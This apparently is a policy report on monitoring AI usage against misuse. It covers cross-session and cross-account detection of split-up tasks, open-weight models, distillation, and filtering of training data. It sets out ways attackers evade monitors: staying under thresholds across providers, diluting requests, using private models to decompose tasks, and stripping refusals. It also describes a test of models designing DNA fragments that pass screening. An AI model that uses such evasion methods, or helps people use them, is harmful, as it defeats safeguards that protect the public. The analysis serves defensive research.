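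The simplest way to detect a task split across sessions is to keep a short list of each user's most suspicious prompts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first trained a classifier on examples of the attacks and tested it on single prompts. Its AUC was 0.89 for jailbreaks but only 0.76 for the parts of split-up tasks. They then stored up to 30 prompts per user and had a language model read the list whenever a new prompt arrived. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one, so the list is of limited use without a capable model to read it.

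The method requires one extra model call per prompt and a little storage. This overhead is small for an experiment, but a large service would presumably need a cascade. A more basic weakness is that the false-positive rate rose sharply for every classifier the team tried when attackers diluted their requests with enough harmless ones.

Giving the monitor everything the user has ever written doesn't solve this. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three monitors that used the same language model. One judged each session separately, one read the complete log, and one read only the 50 most suspicious fragments. When the attacks left no trace in any single session, the first two lost about half their recall, even though the logs fitted easily within the model's context window. The third avoided such a drop. The test had only 54 scenarios in each of its two parts and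 used models from one company, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures.

The study also notes that reshuffling the monitor's list of fragments after every message adds computation. A language model can reuse its earlier computation only up to the first change in the text, so the monitor has to process most of the reshuffled list again. A stable ranking therefore takes less computation, even if one that changes more often would be slightly more accurate.

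Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, take a different approach and record what a user has obtained, without trying to work out what the user wants. Experts first list the parts that a particular attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the answers and marks which parts they supplied. Suppose an attack has five parts. Monday's session supplies the first and fourth, and Thursday's supplies the second and fourth:

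Monday: 1 0 0 1 0
Thursday: 0 1 0 1 0
Total so far: 1 1 0 1 0

The total has a 1 wherever any session has a 1, so the user now has three of the five parts. If the provider has set the threshold at half, the system flags the account. Asking for the fourth part again doesn't change the total, and neither does a month of harmless conversation.

In tests involving phishing and an incendiary weapon, Magnet's recall was 75.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for a monitor that judged each session separately. The published scores imply that Magnet's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was about 95 per cent, almost the same as the other monitor's 96.2 per cent.

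As with the classifiers, that precision would fall sharply on a real service, where attackers are rare. If half of the test scenarios were attacks, Magnet flagged about 3.5 per cent of the harmless ones. With one attacker among 100,000 users, it would then flag about 3,500 innocent people and have a three in four chance of flagging the attacker.

The total also never falls, so a security professional who used the same account for years would gradually collect most of the parts of many attacks. The system can detect only the attacks that experts have listed. But a provider could keep the total without keeping the conversations, which might make the system acceptable to some customers who insist on zero retention.

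### Linking accounts by what they ask

Isak and Dressman assume the attacker stays on one account. If the attacker uses several, the provider can look for connections between the requests themselves. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this to detect hacking while the requests are still coming in.

An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then places it in a cluster with similar requests from other accounts. Comparing a request with the centre of each cluster takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious material, or a single request looks suspicious by itself, a language model is used to check whether the most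 suspicious items, taken together, belong to one attack.

The team hid attacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The system caught 65.8 per cent of the attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47 per cent of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-positive rate caught 55 per cent. The new system added almost no delay for about 99 per cent of requests, because it rarely did the compute-intensive reading.

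This is a modest improvement. The false-positive rate is about thirty times the 0.05 per cent in Anthropic's live trial, although the trial counted single queries rather than conversations. The system caught more than 80 per cent of attacks when there were only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, but its performance fell as harmless traffic increased. A large provider may have millions of harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

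Six people then attacked the system for two months with full knowledge of how it worked, using 1,159 user identities. They found that one attack could be scattered over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed its detection, so the team changed the monitor to examine related clusters together. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variations of the same trick on different accounts. This could help detect someone who buys a finished jailbreak and leaves no record of failed attempts, if other customers of the same seller are using it too.

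A provider cannot always tell from the requests alone who is working together. Suppose three new accounts ask for parts A, B and C of a dangerous task. They might belong to three students with separate assignments or to one attacker who will combine the answers. The provider may see exactly the same thing in both cases, because they differ in what happens to the answers afterwards. Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor relying on the requests alone can offer strong protection while rarely blocking honest users if attackers can keep opening accounts the provider cannot link and can try again after each refusal.

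This result makes identity checks more important. The provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a payment card, a device or a verified name, or it has to make new accounts expensive.

### Ten answers from three providers

Suppose an attacker needs ten answers, none of them alarming alone, and every provider flags an account once it has obtained five of the ten. With a single provider and a single account, the fifth answer triggers the flag. With three providers, the attacker can get four answers from one and three from each of the others without being flagged.

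In general, an attacker who needs N answers can stay below a threshold of k with m separate providers if

m · (k − 1) ≥ N

Here the limit is 3 × 4 = 12, which is more than the attacker needs. With two providers the limit would be 8, and at least one would raise a flag before the attacker finished.

The providers could each lower the threshold to four, which would limit the attacker to nine answers but also flag more honest people. Suppose a researcher in the field has a 20 per cent chance of needing any one of the ten answers, independently of the others. The chance of needing at least five is 3.3 per cent, and the chance of needing at least four is 12.1 per cent, so lowering the threshold would nearly quadruple the number of researchers flagged.

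If the three providers pool their counts instead, they can keep the threshold at five and will notice the attacker at the fifth answer, whichever of them gives it. No more than 3.3 per cent of researchers would be flagged, the same share as if everyone used one provider. An agreement between just two of them would be enough in this example, because the pair would count as one provider in the formula. A fourth company outside the agreement would again let the attacker collect extra answers without being flagged, and a model running on the attacker's own computer would have no threshold.

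Pooling counts is much more demanding than the sharing companies do now. Anthropic told other AI companies how the dating studio had used their models, and told them when people in its weapons cases had worked on their platforms. In each case, Anthropic had already found the operation. In the example of the ten answers, none of the three companies has found anything, so none has a reason to contact the others.

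The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, offers a more regular channel. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They can warn each other about a new jailbreak or a pattern of requests without sharing personal data, and such warnings help every member's monitoring. But to piece together the answers one person got from different companies, the companies have to establish that they are dealing with the same person, and share information about people who have probably done nothing wrong.

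They would also need a common list of the parts to count. OpenAI does not publish the details of its biological attack scenarios because they could help an attacker, though it has shown them to selected outside experts. A list shared among many companies would be harder to keep secret.

Within its own services, at least, OpenAI rightly assesses GPT-6 Astra's hacking risk at the level of the whole operation or campaign. Its threat model includes users who combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products. The worst cases it considers include an attack that spreads by itself between computers, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial institutions that costs billions of dollars.

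The safeguards only partly address this threat, because the wider monitoring that OpenAI added for Astra covers users it has already assessed as high-risk, and splitting up a task is meant to keep the user out of that group. OpenAI also has a system that combines warning signs from a person's separate conversations about self-harm or violence. Those signs are probably easier to combine than signs of a split-up task, since a troubled person may say something worrying in several conversations, while a careful attacker tries to make every request look harmless.

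### Does splitting a task take an expert?

Splitting a task well seems to require knowledge that a novice lacks, which is one reason for optimism. The attacker has to know the task's parts, ask for each without mentioning the others, recognise wrong answers and fit the right ones together. Someone who could do this for a biological weapon would need much less help from a model. A novice's most useful question, what to do and in what order, is the one that reveals the plan. The weapons cases fit this argument, since Anthropic says the people developing weapons already had expertise in the hardware.

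However, a capable model without monitoring could do the splitting for a novice. The novice would describe the whole plan to that model in private, then send only the harmless-looking questions it wrote to a stronger model elsewhere. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that a downloadable model too weak to solve difficult hacking exercises on its own could solve some of them by dividing the work among stronger agents.

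This reply is convincing for hacking but less so for biology. In the hacking exercises, a program could check whether the task was complete, so the weaker model could detect its mistakes and try again. A novice with a list of ten answers about a virus has no such check. If each answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right and suitable for the plan, there is only about a 35 per cent chance that all ten are right and suitable. Testing a biological plan requires an experiment, which may take weeks and fail for reasons nobody anticipated.

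Failed experiments also lead to questions that no one could have prepared in advance. To get useful help, the novice has to describe what is growing in the dish, what has already been done to it and what went wrong, and each detail gives the monitor more information. The private model could try to disguise these questions too, but leaving out too much would make the answers worse.

Splitting therefore probably still hides experts better than novices when the task involves laboratory work, and a provider can reasonably expect to catch some novices who try it. Catching them will get harder as downloadable models improve. Sun and colleagues consider an attacker whose own model can divide up a task but cannot complete it. A somewhat better model would make the division easier, and a much better one could complete the task without a provider's help.

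## Open-weight models and local computing

Someone with a good enough open-weight model doesn't need to split up a harmful task or disguise it, because no provider reads the requests. Premise 2 (inspection) then fails completely, so the classifiers, account reviews and bans that depend on it don't work.

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) can no longer detect misuse, control who has access, repair safeguards as people find weaknesses, or withdraw the model. Anthropic can respond to a jailbreak by changing the safeguards for every Claude user. Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models, can improve the next version, but people can keep using the one they have already downloaded. Anyone with the weights can also remove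 the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

### Whose computer runs the model

Where the model runs determines what others can see of its use. In this table, a host is a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access to them.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the prompts | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own computers | Only the user | Nobody |
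| Rented computers | Normally only the user | The cloud company |
| A host's service | The host | The host |

Memory is the main obstacle to running open-weight models on a personal computer. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, which would fill 44 high-end consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Google's open Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, would need about 16 gigabytes and fit on one card. Most people therefore cannot run the strongest open models at home, but a university, a company or a state laboratory could.

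Renting cloud servers removes most of this obstacle. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded a model from the Chinese company Z.ai and ran it on cloud servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In such cases, the cloud company knows who is paying, for which processors and for how long, but it doesn't normally monitor what the customer's software is doing.

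A host sees as much as Anthropic or OpenAI would, so it can screen prompts and answers with classifiers or probes. But hosts differ, and an attacker can look for one that doesn't screen. CAISI warns that tests of GLM-5.2 through a host might give different results from CAISI's own tests, especially for safeguards.

An attacker would not save money by choosing a monitored model. AISI estimated the cost of one long simulated hacking attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models.

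Some users of Chinese AI services have reached a monitored model without knowing it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about a single person to what they believed was Moonshot's Kimi model. Such forwarding offers little protection against misuse, because anyone who runs the weights privately can keep their requests from being sent elsewhere.

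### Groups that use both kinds of model

A defence researcher in China, whom Anthropic calls GTG-17002, used Claude to write software for electronic warfare. The software had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. It analysed an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts, and ranked which to suppress first. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

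The researcher also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the researcher, but it could not control that model. Anthropic presumably knew about the model only because the researcher was using Claude to build software that worked with it.

A second case comes from Mali, where a single subscriber, probably a consultant, had Claude design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and runs entirely on local computers with local models. Anthropic's ban interrupted the design work but did not stop the surveillance.

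These users could run a model privately but still used Claude for engineering, which suggests that the local models were not yet good enough for that part of the work. Using Claude also gave Anthropic a chance to find them. As open models improve, such people will have less reason to risk being found.

### The timing argument

Monitoring can still protect against a new capability for as long as only closed models have it. If a closed model first reaches the capability in month t, and open models trail by L months, an attacker who wants it has to go through a provider until month

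t + L

People with only consumer hardware must wait another H months for a model small enough to run at home, so monitoring covers them until t + L + H. If L is six months and H is eight (an invented figure), a capability that appears in January becomes available in July to anyone who can rent data-centre processors, and the following March to anyone with a powerful home computer.

Monitoring therefore delays a patient attacker by only L months, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders do with it. AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders who can already use the strongest closed models. If they need D months to prepare, the public is exposed for D − L months. With a six-month lag, a software company that can fix a flaw in three months has time to spare, but a country that needs two years to develop and stockpile a vaccine is exposed for 18 months.

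Some closed models never reach the general public. Mythos Preview showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, and Anthropic has withheld it from ordinary customers. When an open model matches it, most people will get access to that level of hacking ability for the first time, and their use will not be monitored.

### How far open models trail

To estimate L, researchers find when a closed model first matched an open model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found an average lag of four months on its index of general ability between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. AISI and CAISI based their estimates mainly on GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open model when Z.ai released it in June 2026.

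| Estimate | Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

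The estimates conflict on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest they are, and CAISI's suggest the opposite. The estimated gap also depends on which model is tested. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers a model CAISI tested only a few months before GLM-5.2.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag, because developers can train their models towards tests that everyone can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

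The same caution applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored 55 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier, in September, and which scored 53. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

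Companies outside China also release open models. Meta and the French company Mistral have published the weights of large models, and Google and OpenAI have published the weights of smaller ones.

### Hacking and biology

Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of L for hacking, but the estimate is unstable. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed, but AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

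In July, Kimi K3 had not matched the most capable American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the American models managed to run arbitrary code on about 20, and Kimi K3 on none. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

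Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three months after Kimi K3. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the new model solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, up from 33.3 per cent for Kimi K3. Because scores can rise this quickly, a lag measured in July may be out of date by November.

None of these estimates covers the skills needed for a biological weapon. AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

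General science scores are weak evidence of how far open models trail the frontier in biology. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 92.9 per cent, whereas on CAISI's test of exploiting software flaws they scored 21.4 and 57.2. If knowledge useful for weapons follows general science, open models may be closer to the frontier in biology than in hacking. However, models that score this near the maximum can still differ greatly in ability, and answering exam questions is very different from working out why an experiment failed. A provider shouldn't count on a six-month lead over open models in biology.

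### Distillation

Closed models can help open models catch up through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to covert campaigns to distill Claude, and has attributed such campaigns to seven Chinese developers since February 2026.

Anthropic attributes the largest, which involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At its peak, it produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. It attributes over 23 million exchanges in the same three months to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with these companies, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

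The campaign also suggests that account bans have limited effect. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

A distilled model inherits some of the teacher's ability but none of the classifiers around it. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model achieve dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

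Classifiers can still make copying harder. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, but Anthropic says its safeguards made the attempt less effective. Z.ai's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse than American models at exploiting flaws. A copyist who gets many ordinary programming answers but few hacking ones could well produce a model that is better at programming than at hacking. Monitoring might then lengthen L in the fields it covers, but only if every leading provider has strong safeguards, because copyists will otherwise use the provider with the weakest.

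### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer who can't monitor a model after release can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological threats from a model's training data. This works better than training a finished model to forget, which a little further training can undo. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo et al., 2026) found that the filtered model's apparent resistance to retraining could disappear after preparation that takes few resources.

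Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical documents, a fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To test the result, they retrained each finished model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model.

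The largest model tested, with about a billion parameters, needed 20 times as much retraining text as a model with filtering alone. For the smallest, with 113 million parameters, the ratio was only three. The method seems to work better as models grow, which is encouraging because real open models are far larger.

The barrier was still low in absolute terms. Retraining the largest model on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of 20 books, was enough to reach the target. The model had originally learned from about 20 billion tokens, so this was 0.01 per cent of its original training. However, it remained worse than the filtered model at answering medical questions, even after about eight times as much retraining. It also lost some ability in biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to preserve.

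Filtering doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that the user supplies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when its prompt included a paper or textbook with the answer. Filtering would therefore hinder an attacker who already has the right papers less than a novice who doesn't know what to look for. A model without the knowledge may also be worse at searching for it, but this hasn't been tested in large models.

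Developers of specialised biological models already filter training data as a safeguard. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein design model, excludes many viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody had tested how well this safeguard works after a model is retrained.

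Filtering training data may do little to limit a model's hacking ability. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of an exploitation test, and the released version solved 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. This is unsurprising, since much of hacking is programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. Filtering is more promising in biology because making a pathogen depends more on specialised knowledge that a developer can leave out.

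### Testing the worst case before release

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it did only slightly better than existing open models.

An open release needs this kind of test because an attacker can change the model. Government tests of Chinese models have been less demanding. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, and AISI made no special effort to bring out the full ability of the open models it tested, so their results are best read as minimum estimates of what an attacker could get from these models. The two institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, which left little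 time to act on any alarming result.

Comparing a new model with existing open ones also has a weakness, because each release can pass the test while the general level of capability keeps rising. Moonshot said it removed the hacking material so that its model would not push the limits of what was freely available, and by its own count DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 85.7 per cent. If every new model were 5 per cent more capable than the last, ten releases would raise the level by 63 per cent. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit, as OpenAI had in its threshold for high risk.

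### What hosts and cloud companies could check

After a model's weights are released, cloud companies could at least verify who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with malicious hacking. But running a finished model takes much less computing than training one. Five B300s, data-centre processors with 288 gigabytes of memory each, have barely enough memory to hold a compressed Kimi K3, and many legitimate businesses rent that many.

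The rental alone therefore provides almost no evidence of what the customer intends. An identity check might deter ordinary criminals and would help the police after an attack. To do more, the cloud company would have to inspect its customers' software, including software run by hospitals and banks that have good reasons to keep their data private. This would make monitoring much more intrusive and weaken premise 5 (lower cost).

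Hosts are a better place to monitor use because they already handle the prompts. A government could require large hosts to screen use of open models for the same dangers that closed providers look for, and hosts could use one text classifier for many models. The rule would mostly affect people without the skill or money to run a large model themselves, who are the novices that current biological safeguards aim to stop. It would have little effect on a state laboratory or a well-funded group.

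### The case for publishing weights

Open weights have advantages, several of which also defeat monitoring. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or retire it. Researchers can study the model's internals, which some of AISI's own safety work requires. Open models also make people less dependent on a few companies, which otherwise decide who may use advanced AI, for what, and how closely they are monitored. For a virologist who doesn't work at a recognised institution, an open model might be the only capable one that will help.

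Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all.

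Both arguments are sound for hacking, where the balance depends on how fast defenders can use the same tools. Papadatos has the stronger case in biology. A defender can install a software patch within hours of getting it, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered, and an open model speeds up only some of that work. Most of the benefits of open weights would also remain if developers left out the knowledge needed to make pathogens, although some virologists would lose a useful tool.

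Any decision to withhold such knowledge has to come before release, so open models need outside review at that point even more than closed ones do. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risk covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones.

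## What usage monitoring sees, compared with watching whole populations

Providers can't monitor a person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, but a camera facing the screen would record each prompt. Population surveillance could therefore close the largest gap in usage monitoring. Whether it would be worthwhile depends on how much more of an attack it would reveal and how it would affect people who aren't planning one.

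### The high-tech panopticon

To show what full surveillance might involve, Bostrom imagines a world where everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions and sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud all day. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. When something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation through the tag, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, including in most buildings and vehicles.

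Bostrom deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name. His system includes some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised recording, and the authorities get it only if at least ten of the citizens think it needs investigating. If each citizen had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless scene, and they judged independently, the panel would send only about 3 per cent of harmless scenes to the authorities.

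Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to around $140 per person per year. For eight billion people that is about $1.1 trillion a year, which he thinks savings from reducing ordinary crime might offset. The number of staff needed would depend on the software's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged each person once a year, officers would face about 22 million false alarms a day. At five minutes each, these would occupy some 230,000 officers on eight-hour shifts, which is a large workforce for the whole world but not an impossible one.

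Bostrom's reservations about mass surveillance are mostly political. A despotic regime could use the system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unusual lives or beliefs. People who think everything they say is on the record may also become guarded and conventional. A government could build the system and leave it switched off, but Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. Waiting to build it is also dangerous, since the system would take years to build and a recipe for mass destruction could spread in days. As a safeguard, he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information a decision requires. He leaves open how likely this is to work.

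He also mentions a milder version in which only people on a list of "heightened concern" wear tags. A provider's record of flagged accounts would be an obvious starting point for that list. If it were used that way, usage monitoring would support population surveillance instead of replacing it.

| | High-tech panopticon | Usage monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it observes | Everyone | Users of monitored models |
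| What it records | Surroundings, movements, speech and screens, almost all the time | Prompts, answers, uploaded files and account details |
| Who controls it | The state | A private company, under the laws of the countries where it operates |
| What a mistaken flag costs | A stranger watches, and an inspector may call | Usually a refusal or a weaker model's answer, sometimes a lost account or a police visit |
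| How to avoid it | Break the law by removing the tag | Use another model or none |

Both systems would make many mistakes, so the difference in how much harm each mistake does matters a great deal. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the earlier example of a billion messages, only one flag in 53,000 was correct, which is about 500 times worse than that ratio. But most of the false flags would lead to nothing worse for the user than a refused answer.

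### A biological attack from idea to release

Suppose three people want to start an epidemic. At first they have only the idea, and nobody else can know about it unless they express it. A provider may learn of it if one of them confides in a chatbot, as some people do. The police would need a tip. Freedom tags would record the three talking, but the software would have to distinguish a real plan from a joke or a film's storyline.

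In the planning stage, the group has to decide what to make and how. The provider has a good chance of noticing if the group asks a monitored model hundreds of questions, but it sees nothing if the group relies on textbooks or a private model. A tag would record the textbooks too, but they wouldn't distinguish the group from honest microbiology students, who own the same ones.

The group then needs materials, which makes a different checkpoint useful. Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that manufacture it. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. Harmless organisms share some genes with dangerous ones, so when the company finds a match, it looks more closely at the sequence and at the customer's reason for wanting it. It can refuse the order if the explanation is unsatisfactory.

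DNA synthesis screening works whichever model or library the attacker used, but it cannot stop a group that obtains a pathogen without ordering its DNA or finds a company that doesn't screen. Capable models might also help attackers disguise an order. A SecureBio test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would pass screening and still assemble into a dangerous virus. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model met all five of the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens. The model did well at getting fragments past screening and less well at making them fit together. Anthropic doubts that the scores predict a working virus and plans to stop using the test, but the result is a reason for companies to check customers as well as sequences.

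A novice who gets help from a model during laboratory work tells it a lot. In the randomised trial that the next part of this comparison draws on, participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day over 39 sessions, or about 900 each, and 60 per cent of participants uploaded images. A series of questions about failing cultures may reveal more than a video, which would mostly show somebody moving clear liquids between tubes, just as a video of vaccine research would. Full surveillance would also capture conversations and written notes, which might reveal the purpose of the work.

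By the time of release, an attacker no longer needs the model. Police might catch a known suspect, and a tag might show someone opening a container in a crowded place, but officers would have only minutes to respond.

| Stage | Model provider | DNA synthesis screening | Police | Population surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Only if an attacker confides in a model | Nothing | Only with a tip | Spoken or written statements |
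| Planning | Questions to a monitored model | Nothing | Only with a tip | Reading, conversations and screens |
| Materials | Questions about suppliers | Orders for listed sequences | Reports from suppliers | Orders, deliveries and thefts |
| Laboratory work | Requests for help when something fails | Further orders | Only with a tip or a search | The work, though perhaps not its purpose |
| Release | Nothing | Nothing | The act, if they already have a suspect | The act, perhaps too late |

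Usage monitoring and DNA screening cover different stages, so together they can catch more than either alone. If monitoring catches a share a of attackers and screening a share b, and their failures are unrelated, the two catch

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If, for illustration, monitoring caught 60 per cent of attackers and screening caught 50 per cent, together they would catch 80 per cent, provided that the chance of escaping one didn't depend on escaping the other. But a careful attacker is likely to avoid both. If everyone who escaped monitoring also escaped screening, the total would be only 60 per cent. Adding a checkpoint therefore helps most when avoiding it takes a different skill or resource from avoiding the others.

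Population surveillance also would not protect the world from a state's own weapons laboratory, because the state runs the surveillance. Bostrom would rely on global governance for that danger. An AI provider in another country might notice such a laboratory, as Anthropic noticed the chikungunya project, although noticing that project did not stop it.

### A cyberattack

A provider can see more of a cyberattack because a model can carry out most of it. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report used AI at every stage. A camera around an operator's neck would have shown a person at a keyboard while agents worked on servers elsewhere. The camera could also record the operator's instructions, but that would help only if the operator's own government chose to act on them. Russia would presumably exempt its foreign intelligence service from such surveillance.

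This advantage grows as the human operator does less. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for hacking, which means that with suitable tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. When a model works this way, the prompts and commands may be the most complete record of the attack. Hackers don't have to place an order comparable to a DNA order, though cloud companies may see the servers they rent, and the victim's security software may detect the break-in. Police usually learn of the attack from the victim.

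### Which attacks need a model?

People have killed with chemical and biological weapons without any help from AI. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people by releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 2001, anthrax spores mailed to American journalists and politicians killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. An insider with access to a pathogen may not need a model. Bostrom notes that American laboratories must now assess staff who handle dangerous pathogens, which addresses this threat more directly than reading prompts does. However, Aum also tried to make biological weapons and failed. Uplift studies try to estimate whether a model would change the outcome of attempts like that.

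*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory study, a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which materials to use.

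Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

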